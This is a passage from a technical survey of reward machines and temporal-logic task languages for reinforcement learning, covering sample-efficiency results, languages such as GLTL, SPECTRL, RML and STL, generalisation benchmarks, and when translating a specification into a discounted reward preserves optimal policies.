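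For an environment with O states and A actions and a machine with Q states, a standard bound for learning on the product grows as QO√A. Bourel and colleagues replace this with √(Q²E + O²A), where E is the largest number of labels that matter in any one machine state. Both expressions are multiplied by the same factors for training time and the difficulty of getting around in the product MDP. With 100 environment states, four actions, four machine states and three relevant labels, the first expression is 800 and the second about 200. The saving is roughly a factor of Q because the learner estimates the environment once rather than separately for each machine state.

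Lin and Zhang (2024), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines*, assume that the learner knows the machine and that episodes have a fixed length H. With O environment states and A actions, the leading term of their regret bound after T steps is √(HOAT), up to a logarithmic factor, and doesn't grow with the number of machine states, Q. An algorithm that ignores the structure can't in general do better than √(HQOAT), which is ten times as large for a machine with 100 states. However, the leading term dominates only when T is at least H³O³A², which is 2 trillion steps for episodes of 50 steps, 100 environment states and four actions. The result therefore describes how regret grows in the very long run and doesn't predict the regret of a real training run.

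They also prove that an agent can explore an environment before anyone has written a reward and collect enough data to plan for any history-dependent reward later. This would let a user write new reward programs without new training runs. But the number of episodes required grows with the fifth power of the number of environment states, and the user still needs an algorithm that can solve the planning problem.

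Trapasso, Iocchi and Patrizi (2025) give more practical figures in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes*. They start from R-Max, an algorithm that treats an action as excellent until it has tried it m times, and so favours actions it hasn't tried enough. On the product MDP, it has to try every combination of environment state, machine state and action m times. With m = 39, the value Trapasso and colleagues chose for their own algorithm, 100 squares with four machine states and four actions require 100 × 4 × 4 × 39 = 62,400 samples.

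QR-Max, an algorithm by Trapasso and colleagues, estimates the environment and the machine separately. The environment takes 100 × 4 × 39 = 15,600 samples. The machine is deterministic, so it needs only one observation for each pair of machine state and square, which adds at most 400. Trapasso and colleagues turn this count into a PAC guarantee. With high probability, the number of steps on which the learner's policy is worse than the best by more than a chosen error is bounded by a polynomial in the size of the problem.

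QR-Max sees only which state the machine is in. A variant, QR-MaxRM, has the whole machine and can apply what it learns to every machine state. The experiments compare the average number of steps to reach an optimal policy over ten runs:

| Environment | QRM | R-Max on the product | QR-Max | QR-MaxRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 grid | 162,040 | 49,759 | 14,483 | 4,150 |
| 12 × 9 office with walls and decorations | 225,140 | 272,080 | 24,222 | 3,125 |
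| 15 × 15 maze with two coffee machines | 9,910,340 | 82,000 | 20,150 | 5,630 |

Estimating the environment separately cuts the number of steps by a factor of 3 to 11, and access to the whole reward machine cuts it by a further factor of 3 to 8. But access isn't enough by itself, since QRM also has the whole reward machine and still needed almost 10 million steps in the maze. Coffee from the nearer coffee machine was worth 1 and coffee from the farther one was worth 1,000, and QRM kept returning to the nearer one for a long time. Its imagined experiences all come from squares the robot has visited, so they don't help it explore the rest of the maze.

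These are small grids on which a learner can count every transition. For tasks with continuous movement, researchers have extended the counterfactual method instead. *Do It for HER* (2026) combines it with hindsight replay, which treats the state a failed attempt reached as if it had been the goal. Each recorded attempt yields two artificial ones for every state of the automaton. *About Time* (2025) adds clocks to reward machines, for tasks with deadlines or minimum waiting times, and generates counterfactual experience for other clock readings as well. On two small benchmarks, this gave significantly higher returns and faster completion.

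The 2020 paper left open how a policy could handle machines it had not seen in training. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) trains a single policy that takes the machine as input, with one neural network to process its graph and another to process what the agent sees. Agents trained on random pairs of machine and map solved almost none of the test problems, because many training pairs are impossible, such as opening a red door on a map without doors. Agents trained with the paper's method, ATLAS, did far better. ATLAS prioritizes pairs on which the agent has done well before but currently falls short, and creates new pairs by making small edits to the machine or the map. However, the training machines had only one to five steps in sequence.

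### What a finite machine can't remember

A reward machine can distinguish two histories only if they leave it in different states, so it can recognise only regular patterns, the kind that regular expressions describe. These include sequences, loops, alternatives and prohibitions. They also include some patterns that past-time formulas can't express, such as "the history has an even number of steps and p is true at every step". The machine can track this by switching between an "even" and an "odd" state for as long as p stays true.

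A reward machine has finitely many states, so it cannot keep an unbounded count. For example, it cannot reward a robot for having taken equal numbers of steps to the left and to the right, because the difference between the two numbers can grow without limit. If the difference never exceeds 100 in either direction, 201 states are enough. Other designs add memory outside the finite set of states, such as the stack in *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

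The number of states can become a problem even when a task needs only finite memory. One task in the world of bouncing balls is to touch a red ball and then a green one. Its machine needs three states: nothing touched, red touched, and done. A harder task adds "blue then cyan" and "magenta then yellow", with the three pairs in any order or interleaved. The machine must record the progress of each pair, so it needs 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 states. Ten such pairs would need 59,049 states, and on a grid of 100 squares the product MDP would have 5.9 million.

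Separate estimates keep the effort of learning the environment from growing at this rate, but the table of values still has an entry for every action in every product state. Each step also triggers a counterfactual update for every machine state, so for very large machines the 2018 paper suggests updating only a random selection of states. Errors in the labels can also put the machine in the wrong state, a problem that *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses.

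The task with three pairs can be described in one sentence, but drawing its 27 states and the arrows between them by hand would be tedious and error-prone. This is a good reason to generate the machine from a shorter text, such as a logical formula or, as in *RM-VLM* (2026), a description in ordinary language.

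## What does a higher-level language for tasks need?

A text that generates a reward machine should be easier to write than the machine itself, and it should suit the way people set tasks. Suppose an office manager gives the coffee robot new tasks for a year. Her experience leads to six requirements:

- She has one text for fetching coffee and another for fetching mail, and wants to join them with "then" or "or". This calls for composition, which means that the meaning of the whole follows from the meanings of its parts.
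- When the furniture moves, the same text should still set the same task, so the language should be independent of the environment.
- "Then" makes sense only if something records what the robot has already done, so the language needs memory.
- A robot that picks up the coffee and gets lost has failed, but it did better than one that never moved. The language should define how much better, or somebody will be tuning bonuses by hand again.
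- "One cup for each visitor" and "within five minutes" call for counting and for quantities such as time, distance and fuel.
- The text has to translate into something that a learning algorithm can use.

These requirements conflict. For instance, a language that can count is more useful to the manager but can leave the learner with infinitely many situations to tell apart.

### Operators that expire

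LTL does well on the first three requirements. Its operators nest freely, its formulas mention labels such as "coffee" instead of particular squares, and an automaton can supply the memory. Littman and colleagues keep these advantages in their variant, geometric linear temporal logic (GLTL), but give every temporal operator a limited life. At each step the operator expires with a small probability μ. The number of steps k that it lasts therefore follows a geometric distribution, with an average of 1/μ:

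- ◇μ p is true if p becomes true within k steps.
- □μ g is true if g stays true for k steps.
- q Uμ p is true if p becomes true within k steps and q is true until then.

(In some passages of the paper, μ is instead the probability of not expiring.)

A GLTL formula compiles into what Littman and colleagues call a specification MDP, which resembles a reward machine with random transitions. The one for □μ g has three states:

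| State | Is g true now? | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Checking (start) | No | Failed |
| Checking | Yes | Succeeded with probability μ, otherwise still checking |
| Succeeded or failed | Either | No change |

The learner receives a reward of 1 on reaching "succeeded". Let g mean that no decoration is broken, and suppose the robot breaks one with probability p at each step. If V is the probability of success while everything is still intact, then

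V = μ + (1 − μ)(1 − p)V, so V = μ/(μ + p − μp).

With μ = 0.1 and p = 0.01, V is about 0.92. Under ordinary LTL, this robot would score 0 on "always g", because a robot that runs forever eventually breaks something. The smoother score also makes the task easier to learn.

Larger formulas are built from smaller ones. To negate a formula, the compiler swaps "succeeded" and "failed". For "and", it runs two specification MDPs side by side. Littman and colleagues tried the formula (¬blue Uμ red) ∧ ◇μ(red ∧ ◇μ green) on a grid of 25 squares, which produced a combined MDP of 98 states. With a row of blue squares in the way, the agent's best policy is to walk around them to reach red, then through them to reach green, because the formula forbids blue only until the agent reaches red. A deadline of exactly 100 steps would need a counter, but random deadlines add no states to track time, because an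 operator has the same chance of expiring at the next step however long it has lasted.

The drawback is that somebody has to choose μ, and the best route depends on its value. Suppose the robot can reach the office in 12 steps with a 5% risk of breaking a decoration, or in 20 steps with no risk. Under LTL, the safe route is better. Under GLTL with μ = 0.01, the short route scores 0.95 × 0.99¹² ≈ 0.84 and the safe route scores 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, so the robot takes the risk. At this μ, avoiding the risk is worth at most five extra steps. Although the formula means the same thing in every office, a value of μ that produces sensible behaviour in a small office may produce reckless behaviour in a large one.

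GLTL also has no measure of partial success, since a run that nearly reaches the coffee scores the same as one that goes nowhere.

### Sequences of subtasks with a graded score

SPECTRL gives up much of the generality of temporal logic to obtain such a measure. Jothimurugan and colleagues built the language on the assumption that users usually have a sequence of high-level steps in mind. Its whole grammar fits on one line:

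```
φ ::= achieve b | φ ensuring b | φ ; φ | φ or φ
```

Here b is a test on the current state, or several tests joined by "and" and "or". A test can be any function the user can program, so it may refer to fuel or distance. Every expression has a yes-or-no meaning and a graded one:

| Expression | True of a run if | Graded score |
|---|---|---|
| achieve b | b is true at some step | Highest score of b at any step |
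| φ ensuring b | φ is true and b is true at every step | Lowest of φ's score and b's scores along the run |
| φ₁ ; φ₂ | The run can be cut so that φ₁ is true of the first part and φ₂ of the second | For the best cut, the lower of the two scores |
| φ₁ or φ₂ | Either is true | The higher of the two scores |

The user supplies a score for each basic test that must be positive exactly when the test is true. For "reach x" the score might be 1 minus the distance to x, and for "avoid O" it might be the distance to O. A run that comes within 0.4 metres of the coffee and then 0.3 metres of the office, while passing 0.2 metres from a vase, scores 0.2, the lowest of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2.

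This definition of partial success depends on units. If the user measures the distance to the vase in centimetres, the vase score becomes 20 and the same run scores 0.6. The learner would then have less reason to keep away from the vase and more reason to stop closer to the coffee. The yes-or-no meaning doesn't change.

Averaging scores can also favor a policy that fails more often. Suppose one policy always scores 0.1, and another scores 0.9 half the time and −0.1 otherwise. The second has the higher average, 0.4, although it fails half the time. For this reason, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, train policies to maximize the probability of success and use the average of a similar score only for evaluation.

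### What SPECTRL compiles to

The compiler turns the text into a task monitor, an automaton with registers that hold real numbers. In the main example, a robot has to reach q and then p while avoiding an obstacle and keeping some fuel. The monitor has four states, which track progress through the task, and four registers. Two registers store how close the robot was to q and p when it completed those subtasks, and the others store its smallest distance from the obstacle and its lowest fuel level so far. At the end, the reward is the smallest of the four register values.

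The robot also has to decide when a subtask is complete. The table's "best cut" is clear only in hindsight, so SPECTRL gives the policy an extra action that advances the monitor. A robot at the edge of the region around q can advance the monitor immediately or first move closer to q for a better score.

By itself, the monitor rewards only runs that reach its final state. For every other run, SPECTRL generates partial credit:

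reward = (best α in the current stage) − 2C × (stages left) + L.

Here α measures how close the robot is to the next stage, C bounds the size of α, and L is a number below the reward of any finished run. With C = 10 and L = 0, in the two-stage task of coffee and then office, a robot that never gets closer than 4 metres to the coffee has α = −3 and earns −3 − 40 = −43. One that picks up the coffee but never gets closer than 8 metres to the office earns −7 − 20 = −27. Since α lies between −C and C, the gap of 2C between consecutive stages ensures that a run that reaches a later stage never scores below one stuck in an earlier stage.

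The formula preserves the order of finished runs and puts them all above unfinished ones. This keeps the best policy the same in a deterministic environment, where each policy produces a single run. With randomness, a policy's value is an average over runs, and preserving the order of runs doesn't preserve the order of averages, so the proof covers only deterministic environments.

The experiments used a simulated robot that moved with some noise on an open plane containing one square obstacle. It had 40 steps to complete each of seven tasks, which ranged from reaching a single point to visiting five points in order. SPECTRL's success rate came close to 100% in all five training runs on the first five tasks, and in four of the five on the last two. Another method, which used a graded score directly as the reward without a monitor, did about as well on some of the short tasks but poorly on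 the three longest, where the right move at a given point depends on where the robot has already been. With the monitor but without the partial credit, the algorithm could learn only if a random policy happened to reach the end of the task. The published learning curves leave out the best and worst of the five runs, so they understate how much the results varied.

### Planning over the subtasks

A SPECTRL specification breaks a task into parts, but the learner still trains on the whole task. This works badly when an early choice determines whether a later step is possible. *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot in the bottom-left of nine connected rooms. It has to reach either the top-left or the bottom-right room, and then the top-right one. The two options look equally good in the specification,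 but walls block the direct way from the bottom-right room to the top-right one.

Their algorithm, DiRL, compiles a specification in the same language into a graph. Each node is a region to reach, and each edge is a subtask, such as getting from the top-left room to the top-right one without hitting an obstacle. The number of nodes grows in proportion to the specification's length. DiRL trains a separate policy for an edge, estimates its success probability P by running it, and gives the edge a weight of −log P. Adding these weights along a path is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the path with the lowest total weight is the most likely to succeed.

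Suppose the robot reaches the top-left room with probability 0.9 and gets from there to the top-right room with probability 0.9. On the route through the bottom-right room, the two probabilities are 0.99 and 0.1. With natural logarithms, the path costs are about 0.21 and 2.31, corresponding to success probabilities of 0.81 and 0.10. A learner that compared only the first legs would choose the worse route, through the bottom-right room.

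DiRL finds the path with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method that always extends the route with the lowest total weight so far. It trains the policy for an edge only when the search needs that edge's weight, so it wastes no training on distant parts of the graph. It also starts that training from the places where the earlier policies leave the robot, because a policy trained from the middle of a room might fail if the robot always arrives in a corner.

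Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that the combined policy satisfies the specification with at least the probability computed for its path. The policy may not be optimal, because DiRL commits to one path through the graph, and the best choice of next room might depend on where in the current room the robot arrives. The method assumes that training can restart from any state the robot has visited, which is easy in a simulator, but a physical robot would have to repeat the earlier legs each time.

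In the nine-room tests, planning mattered when the robot had to choose a room and then continue to another. One rival method learned one of the two tasks of this kind, and the others learned neither. Most rivals did reasonably well when the task was one leg or a choice between two rooms. In a building with 16 rooms, DiRL learned good policies for all five increasingly long tasks. None of the rivals, which included SPECTRL and two methods based on reward machines, got past the second. The number of training steps DiRL needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of edges in the graph. DiRL also learned three tasks with a simulated robot arm whose state consists of 25 numbers. In one, the arm had to grip a block, lift it and carry it to a given point. The other methods were ineffective on the arm tasks.

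Jothimurugan and colleagues wrote the reward machines in this comparison themselves, and other encodings might have done better. Still, the experiment suggests that a language should expose its structure to the learner in a form that supports planning, since a single reward signal hides most of that structure.

DiRL inherits the limits of SPECTRL's grammar, which cannot express loops such as "repeat this until the shelf is empty" or conditions such as "if the door is locked, go round". Jothimurugan and colleagues suggest adding both in later work.

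### Many languages, one machine

Writing a separate learning algorithm for each language takes a lot of work. Camacho and colleagues propose translating these languages into reward machines, much as compilers for different programming languages can produce the same machine code. The languages they list include regular expressions, LTL for finite runs, past-time LTL, and parts of Golog, a logic-based language with loops and if-then-else.

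LTL for finite runs has the same operators as ordinary LTL, but a run has a last step, which a formula can refer to as "final". Camacho and colleagues write a specification as Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove did, as a list of formulas with numbers attached. The translation has two stages:

1. Turn each formula into a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the histories of which the formula is true.
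2. Run all the automata side by side. A state of the reward machine is a list with one state from each automaton, and its reward is the sum of the numbers for the automata that are now in an accepting state.

Camacho and colleagues prove that the machine gives the same rewards as the list of formulas. As with past-time formulas, a formula that stays true after the delivery would give its reward again at every step. Their version of the office task therefore also requires that, after picking up the coffee, the robot is at the office only at the final step.

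A regular expression can state the same task more briefly. Write n for a step with no label, and c and o for coffee and office. The expression

(n | o)\* c (n | c)\* o

matches a history exactly when it ends with the first delivery and contains no decoration. The star means "any number of times", and the bar means "or". A step onto a decoration matches nothing in the expression, so it rules out any later reward. This translates into an automaton with four states, as many as the hand-drawn machine has.

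Other short texts produce very large machines. To reward the robot whenever it was at the coffee exactly ten steps ago, a machine must record whether the robot was there at each of the last ten steps, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. For LTL on finite runs, the number of states can grow double-exponentially in the worst case, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a formula of length n, which is 256 for n = 3 and more than 4 billion for n = 5. Combining formulas also multiplies their states, as in the tasks with pairs of coloured balls.

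Camacho and colleagues note that translation tools nevertheless work well in practice. Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026), in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, are less satisfied, because the translation typically produces large automata that obscure the original task. Both can be right, because a large automaton does little harm to a user who never looks at it, just as most programmers don't read the machine code their compiler produces. Its size matters more when someone is trying to find out why a robot received a reward, or when a learner keeps separate values for every state.

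A common target also limits what its source languages can express. A finite reward machine can't keep an unlimited count, so no language that compiles into one can specify a task that requires such a count.

### Counts, clocks and facts about the world

Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli (2025), in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language*, use a language that Ferrando and other researchers had designed for checking software while it runs. The Runtime Monitoring Language (RML) has variables, arithmetic and conditions. Suppose a robot may load any number of cups and must then unload exactly as many. With a for loading a cup and b for unloading one, a slightly simplified specification is:

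```
Main = A<1>
A<n> = a (A<n+1> or B<n-1>)
B<n> = if (n > 0) b B<n-1> else b
```

The monitor starts at A<1>. After one load it allows either another load, as A<2>, or unloading, as B<0>. If the robot loads a second cup and then starts to unload, the monitor is at B<1>, which requires one unloading and then B<0>, which requires another. A finite reward machine can do this for any fixed maximum number of cups, but no single finite machine can do it for every number.

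Variables also shorten the specifications of tasks that a reward machine could express in principle. Suppose the robot counts visitors and should use the small coffee pot if there are fewer than M, and the large one otherwise. Donnelly and colleagues show that a reward machine needs M separate branches for such a task, one for each count it has to distinguish. In RML, the threshold is a number in the specification, which has two branches whatever the value of M.

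Even when the text of a specification stays the same size, the learner's problem grows with the count, because the agent's state includes what remains of the specification. A<5> and A<6>, for example, are different states. If the count has no limit, neither does the number of states, and the convergence guarantee for tabular Q-learning no longer applies. Donnelly and colleagues kept the counts in their experiments to 10 or less. In one experiment, a square on a grid displayed a number N, and the agent had to visit two other squares and then a third one N times. RML agents learned the task for every N from 1 to 10. A rival design with counters failed above 3, but only because it had been set up for inputs up to 3. Within that range, it learned faster than RML when it used counterfactual experience.

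A second experiment, with N fixed at 1, tested whether the agent needs to see the monitor's state. Agents that saw it learned the task within 1,000 episodes, while agents that received only the rewards didn't learn it reliably. The same step onto the same square seemed to these agents to sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

RML has a limited notion of partial success. After each event, its verdict is "true", "false", "currently true" or "currently false", where "currently" means later events could still change it. The designer attaches rewards to these verdicts and can add a bonus whenever the remaining specification changes. This bonus isn't the safe form of shaping. In the task with the cups, every extra load changes the specification, so a robot could collect bonuses forever by loading and never unloading.

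The basic statements of signal temporal logic (STL) are inequalities on measured quantities, such as "the distance to the charger is at most 1", and its operators can carry real-time limits. Bozkurt and colleagues give the example of a robot that must eventually reach a target region and, from then on, return within one time unit whenever it leaves. When the time between observations varies, an ordinary reward machine cannot express this limit, because finitely many states cannot store an arbitrary clock reading.

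Their version starts a new clock each time the robot leaves the region and treats measurements near the boundary as uncertain. In their worked example, the region runs from 3 to 5 and the robot is at 3.1, which the machine treats as a 0.6 probability of being inside. Half of the remaining 0.4 goes to a new branch, in which the robot has one time unit to return. The other half stays in the branch that monitors for later departures, bringing that branch's weight to 0.8. The machine gives a reward of 0.1 times this weight, or 0.08. If a branch misses its deadline, its weight never contributes to the reward again.

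The rewards are scaled so that the highest possible return is 1. Bozkurt and colleagues prove that a policy that achieves this return satisfies the formula with probability 1. The memory can grow without limit as clocks accumulate, so they cap the number of clocks and count any clock beyond the cap as a failure. In simulations of tasks with long time spans, they report faster learning and higher success rates than with rewards computed from the graded STL score.

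Gómez Ruiz and colleagues avoid the translation and keep the reward machine small and readable, but the user has to draw it. The machine represents the stages of the task, and the user writes STL formulas for the events that move it from one stage to the next. A formula can also detect that the agent is stuck and end the episode. The researchers recommend formulas that cover only a short stretch of time, because the score of a formula about a whole episode gives little information until the episode ends.

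RLang, a language that Rafael Rodriguez-Sanchez, Benjamin Spiegel and colleagues introduced in 2022, covers the whole decision problem. Besides rewards, an RLang program can include a partial description of how the world works or advice on what to do in certain states. For example, it can specify that walking into a wall leaves the robot where it is. A reward machine can't express this because it outputs only rewards. Such facts may save the learner a lot of exploration, but they tie the program to a particular kind of environment. The manager could reuse her coffee task in a new building, but she would have to check whether the program's description of the old building still applies.

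### Tasks the agent has never seen

All these methods train an agent on tasks specified in advance. The office manager would prefer to write a new task and have the robot do it without further training. If the language is compositional, the new task combines familiar words in a new way, and an agent that has learned what the words mean could in principle carry it out.

*SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. It has 19 environment variants, in which an LTL formula specifies which letters or coloured regions an agent must reach and which it must avoid. Their positions are random in every episode, so the agent can't memorise a route. The benchmark provides the labels and reports whether the run satisfied the formula, but it doesn't provide a reward function.

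They compared five methods on formulas like those in training and on more complex formulas of kinds the agents had not met. The table shows the share of runs that succeeded, first on familiar and then on unfamiliar formulas:

| Method | What guides the policy | Letter grid | Coloured zones | Robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTL2Action | The remaining formula | 0.59 → 0.01 | 0.58 → 0.04 | 0.37 → 0.00 |
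| RAD-embeddings | A summary of the automaton | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.92 → 0.69 | 0.96 → 0.75 |
| GCRL-LTL | Subgoals from a search of the automaton | 0.76 → 0.66 | 0.85 → 0.63 | 0.90 → 0.82 |
| DeepLTL | A sequence of subgoals | 0.83 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.71 | 0.98 → 0.95 |
| GenZ-LTL | The current subgoal only | 0.98 → 0.94 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

LTL2Action, whose neural network reads the whole remaining formula, almost never succeeded on unfamiliar formulas. GenZ-LTL, whose policy handles one subgoal at a time, did almost as well on them as on familiar ones. This is probably because even a complicated new formula breaks down into steps the agent has practised many times, such as "reach green while avoiding blue". DiRL relies on the same kind of decomposition. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of handling one subgoal at a time, because the methods differ in other ways too. For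 example, only GenZ-LTL treats things to avoid as strict constraints.

Strict constraints seem to matter most in tasks that never end. When agents on the letter grid had to keep returning to five letters while avoiding six others, GCRL-LTL visited a forbidden letter in 56% of runs, DeepLTL in 37% and GenZ-LTL in 3%. Guo and colleagues also computed the shortest solutions for this grid, and every method took longer routes than necessary on tasks that combined letters to reach with letters to avoid.

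Results were weaker when several robots shared a formula. Guo and colleagues took policies trained for a single robot and used them for teams. On tasks where the robots had to be in the same region at the same time, the best method succeeded in 69% of runs. The robots couldn't communicate, so one couldn't wait for another that was running late.

The unfamiliar formulas also used only labels that the agents knew from training. An agent trained on green, blue, yellow and magenta regions could follow a new instruction about them, but the benchmark didn't test instructions about a red region. Guo and colleagues list new labels among the open problems. The office manager's robot might therefore handle "mail, then coffee, but not past the meeting room" on the first attempt if it knows all three places, but it would still need training and a detector for plants to follow "water the plants".

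## When is the translation from specification to reward correct?

A compiler is correct if the compiled program does what the source code means on every input. Alur and colleagues make this requirement precise for translators that turn specifications into rewards. The translator receives the specification and the environment's states, actions, starting state and labelling function, but not the transition probabilities, which are unknown before learning starts. It outputs a reward, possibly from a reward machine, and a discount factor if the reward needs one. The translation is optimality-preserving if, whatever the transition probabilities are, every policy that is best for the reward is also best for the specification.

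The condition requires every policy that maximizes the reward to be optimal for the specification, but not the reverse. If five policies are optimal for the specification, the translation may give the highest reward to just one of them, since the learner needs only one. The condition also doesn't constrain policies that earn less than the highest reward, so a policy that earns almost that much could still be useless for the task.

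### Tasks with a deadline

If a fixed number of steps settles whether a run satisfies the specification, a correct translation is easy. For example, the office robot might have to deliver the coffee within 100 steps without touching a decoration. The reward is 1 after step 100 if the run satisfied the specification, and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.99, discounting reduces that 1 to 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. A policy that succeeds with probability q has an average return of 0.37q, so in every environment, policies with a higher probability of success have a higher average return. In their 2025 tutorial, Jothimurugan and colleagues use this argument for all specifications with a fixed horizon. The reward requires memory, but only of the office task's four states and a clock, which together have about 400 combinations.

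The robot must receive its reward at the deadline, not on delivery. If it were rewarded on delivery, it would choose the risky 12-step route over the safe 20-step one, as it did under GLTL, even though both routes meet the deadline and the safe one succeeds more often. A discount factor of 0.99 has the same effect here as an operator that expires with probability 0.01 at each step.

### Waiting for the lift

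The specification "eventually s₁" has no deadline, so there is no last step at which to give the reward. Jothimurugan and colleagues show the problem this causes with a small example, which we can picture as a robot that has to reach an office upstairs. Action a₁ is to try the stairs, which gets the robot to the office in one step half the time and otherwise leaves it stuck for good. Action a₂ is to go and wait for a lift, which takes the robot upstairs with probability ε at each step. The lift comes eventually, so a₂ satisfies the specification with probability 1 and a₁ with probability 0.5.

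Now give the robot a reward of 1 for every step it spends in the office. Arriving after k steps is worth γᵏ/(1 − γ), and averaging over the possible arrival times gives

return of a₁ = γ / (2(1 − γ)),

return of a₂ = εγ² / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ + γε)).

The lift comes out ahead only if γε/(1 − γ + γε) exceeds one half, which simplifies to

ε > (1 − γ)/γ.

With γ = 0.99, the robot takes the stairs unless the lift comes with a probability of more than about 0.0101 per step.

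| Chance of the lift per step | Average wait in steps | Return of a₁, γ = 0.99 | Return of a₂, γ = 0.99 | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 49.5 | 89.9 | above 0.909 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 49.5 | 49.3 | above 0.9901 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 49.5 | 8.9 | above 0.9990 |

For any particular lift, a discount factor above 1/(1 + ε) gives the right choice. But the translator has to set the discount factor without access to ε, and any factor below 1 gives the wrong choice if the lift is slow enough.

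### No discounted reward works for every environment

Changing the reward, for example by adding a bonus for going to the lift, would be a mistake in a building where the lift is broken. Alur and colleagues prove that this difficulty is general. Their proof starts by assuming that some reward and discount factor are correct for "eventually s₁" whatever the probabilities.

1. In one building, the stairs always work and the lift never comes. The stairs are the only way to satisfy the specification, so the run that takes them must have a higher return than the run that waits forever. Call the difference g.
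2. Because of discounting, there is a step t after which all remaining rewards together are worth less than half of g.
3. In another building, the stairs fail very rarely and the lift comes very rarely, so that a robot waiting for it is almost certain still to be there at step t. The lift now gets the robot upstairs with probability 1 and the stairs with a probability slightly below 1, so waiting is the best policy for the specification.
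4. The average returns have hardly changed from the first building, so the stairs still have the higher one. The reward therefore makes the wrong policy best.

With a reward of 1 per step in the office and γ = 0.99, taking stairs that fail one time in a hundred has a return of about 98, while waiting for a lift that comes once in a thousand steps has a return of 8.9.

The proof doesn't use any limit on memory, so it also covers rewards that depend on the whole history. A small change adapts it to "always" specifications. However, it assumes that the designer knows nothing about the probabilities. A designer who knows that the lift comes with probability at least 0.001 per step can use γ = 0.9995 in this example and get the right behaviour.

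### Changing the environment too

The translations so far leave the environment unchanged, but Alur and colleagues also define a broader kind, called a sampling-based reduction, which may replace the environment with a modified one. The learner must be able to simulate the modified environment using only the original simulator, so each new state contains an original state, possibly with extra information. Each step either changes only the extra information, or takes one step in the original simulator and updates the extra information. The translator fixes the probability of each kind of step in advance. The reduction also needs a rule for converting a policy in the new environment into one for the original. The product MDP is an example, with the machine state as the extra information.

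A reduction can also turn a reward with several discount factors into one with a single discount factor. Suppose γ is 0.9 in some states and 0.99 in the others. The new environment uses 0.99 everywhere, but each step in the first group of states has a 1-in-11 chance of ending the run. Future rewards then count for 0.99 × 10/11 = 0.9 of their value, as before. Rewards earned in those states are multiplied by 1.1 to make up for the runs that end. A simulator can implement these changes with random draws, without using the environment's own probabilities.

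The test of correctness stays the same: the best policies in the new environment must convert into best policies for the original specification.

### Tasks that never end

Many proposed reductions concern tasks such as □◇c, which requires a patrolling robot to return to its charger again and again. A finite automaton with some states marked as accepting can check such a task, and a run satisfies the formula if it visits those states infinitely often. An obvious reward is 1 for each such visit.

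*Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives an example in which this reward fails. Action A leads to an accepting state that the agent revisits every second step. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. A always satisfies the task, but its return is 1/(1 − γ²), while B's expected return is α/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.6, these are about 50 and 60, so the agent chooses B and accepts a 40% risk of failure to get more frequent visits.

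Voloshin and colleagues state that B is the better action for every γ once α exceeds one half, but by their formula the threshold is 1/(1 + γ), which only approaches one half as γ approaches 1. Lowering γ to 0.6 would make A the better action here. But the waiting example needs a high γ, so a designer who doesn't know the environment can't tell whether to raise or lower it.

Two methods from 2019 avoid rewarding a run for how often it visits accepting states. One, by Ernst Moritz Hahn and colleagues and restated by Alur and colleagues as a sampling-based reduction, adds a final state to the product MDP. After each visit to an accepting state, the run moves to the final state with probability 1 − λ, and the learner tries to maximise the probability of reaching it. A run that would otherwise visit accepting states forever reaches the final state with probability 1, however long the gaps between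 visits. A run that would otherwise make ten visits and then fail still reaches it with probability 1 − λ¹⁰. This undeserved credit shrinks as λ approaches 1, from about 10% at λ = 0.99 to about 1% at λ = 0.999.

*Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses two discount factors. An accepting state gives a reward of 1 − γ_B and discounts the future by γ_B. Every other state gives no reward and discounts by γ, which must be much closer to 1 than γ_B is. In the paper's experiments, γ_B was 0.99 and γ was 0.99999. With these values, the patrol that recharges every second step scores 0.999 once it is under way, and the risky one averages α, so the agent takes the risk only if α is above 0.999.

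Bozkurt and colleagues prove that as γ approaches 1 (and γ_B more slowly), every policy's value approaches its probability of satisfying the formula. Because there are finitely many policies to compare, the best policy for the reward is also best for the formula for γ above some threshold. In one test, a robot that slipped sideways 20% of the time had to reach a safe square on a 20-square grid and stay there without entering a dangerous one. The shortest route had a 20% chance of entering a dangerous square. After 100,000 training episodes, the robot had learned a longer route that almost surely avoided danger.

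Neither method meets the condition for an optimality-preserving translation, because the required λ or γ depends on the transition probabilities. In the waiting example, raising γ to 0.99999 allows the lift to arrive as rarely as about once in 100,000 steps, rather than once in 100, but the translation still fails if the lift is slower. The usual practice is to choose a very high value and hope that it is high enough. However, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) point out in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that most learning algorithms for discounted rewards become less stable as the discount factor approaches 1.

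### Stopping the clock between visits

Voloshin and colleagues go further than Bozkurt and colleagues and don't discount at all outside accepting states, which they call eventual discounting. Each visit to an accepting state gives a reward of 1 and multiplies later rewards by γ.

This solves the waiting example exactly. For any nonzero ε, the lift has a return of 1/(1 − γ) and the stairs have half that. The impossibility theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes a discount factor below 1 in every state. This also ranks the two patrols correctly, with returns of 1/(1 − γ) and α/(1 − γ).

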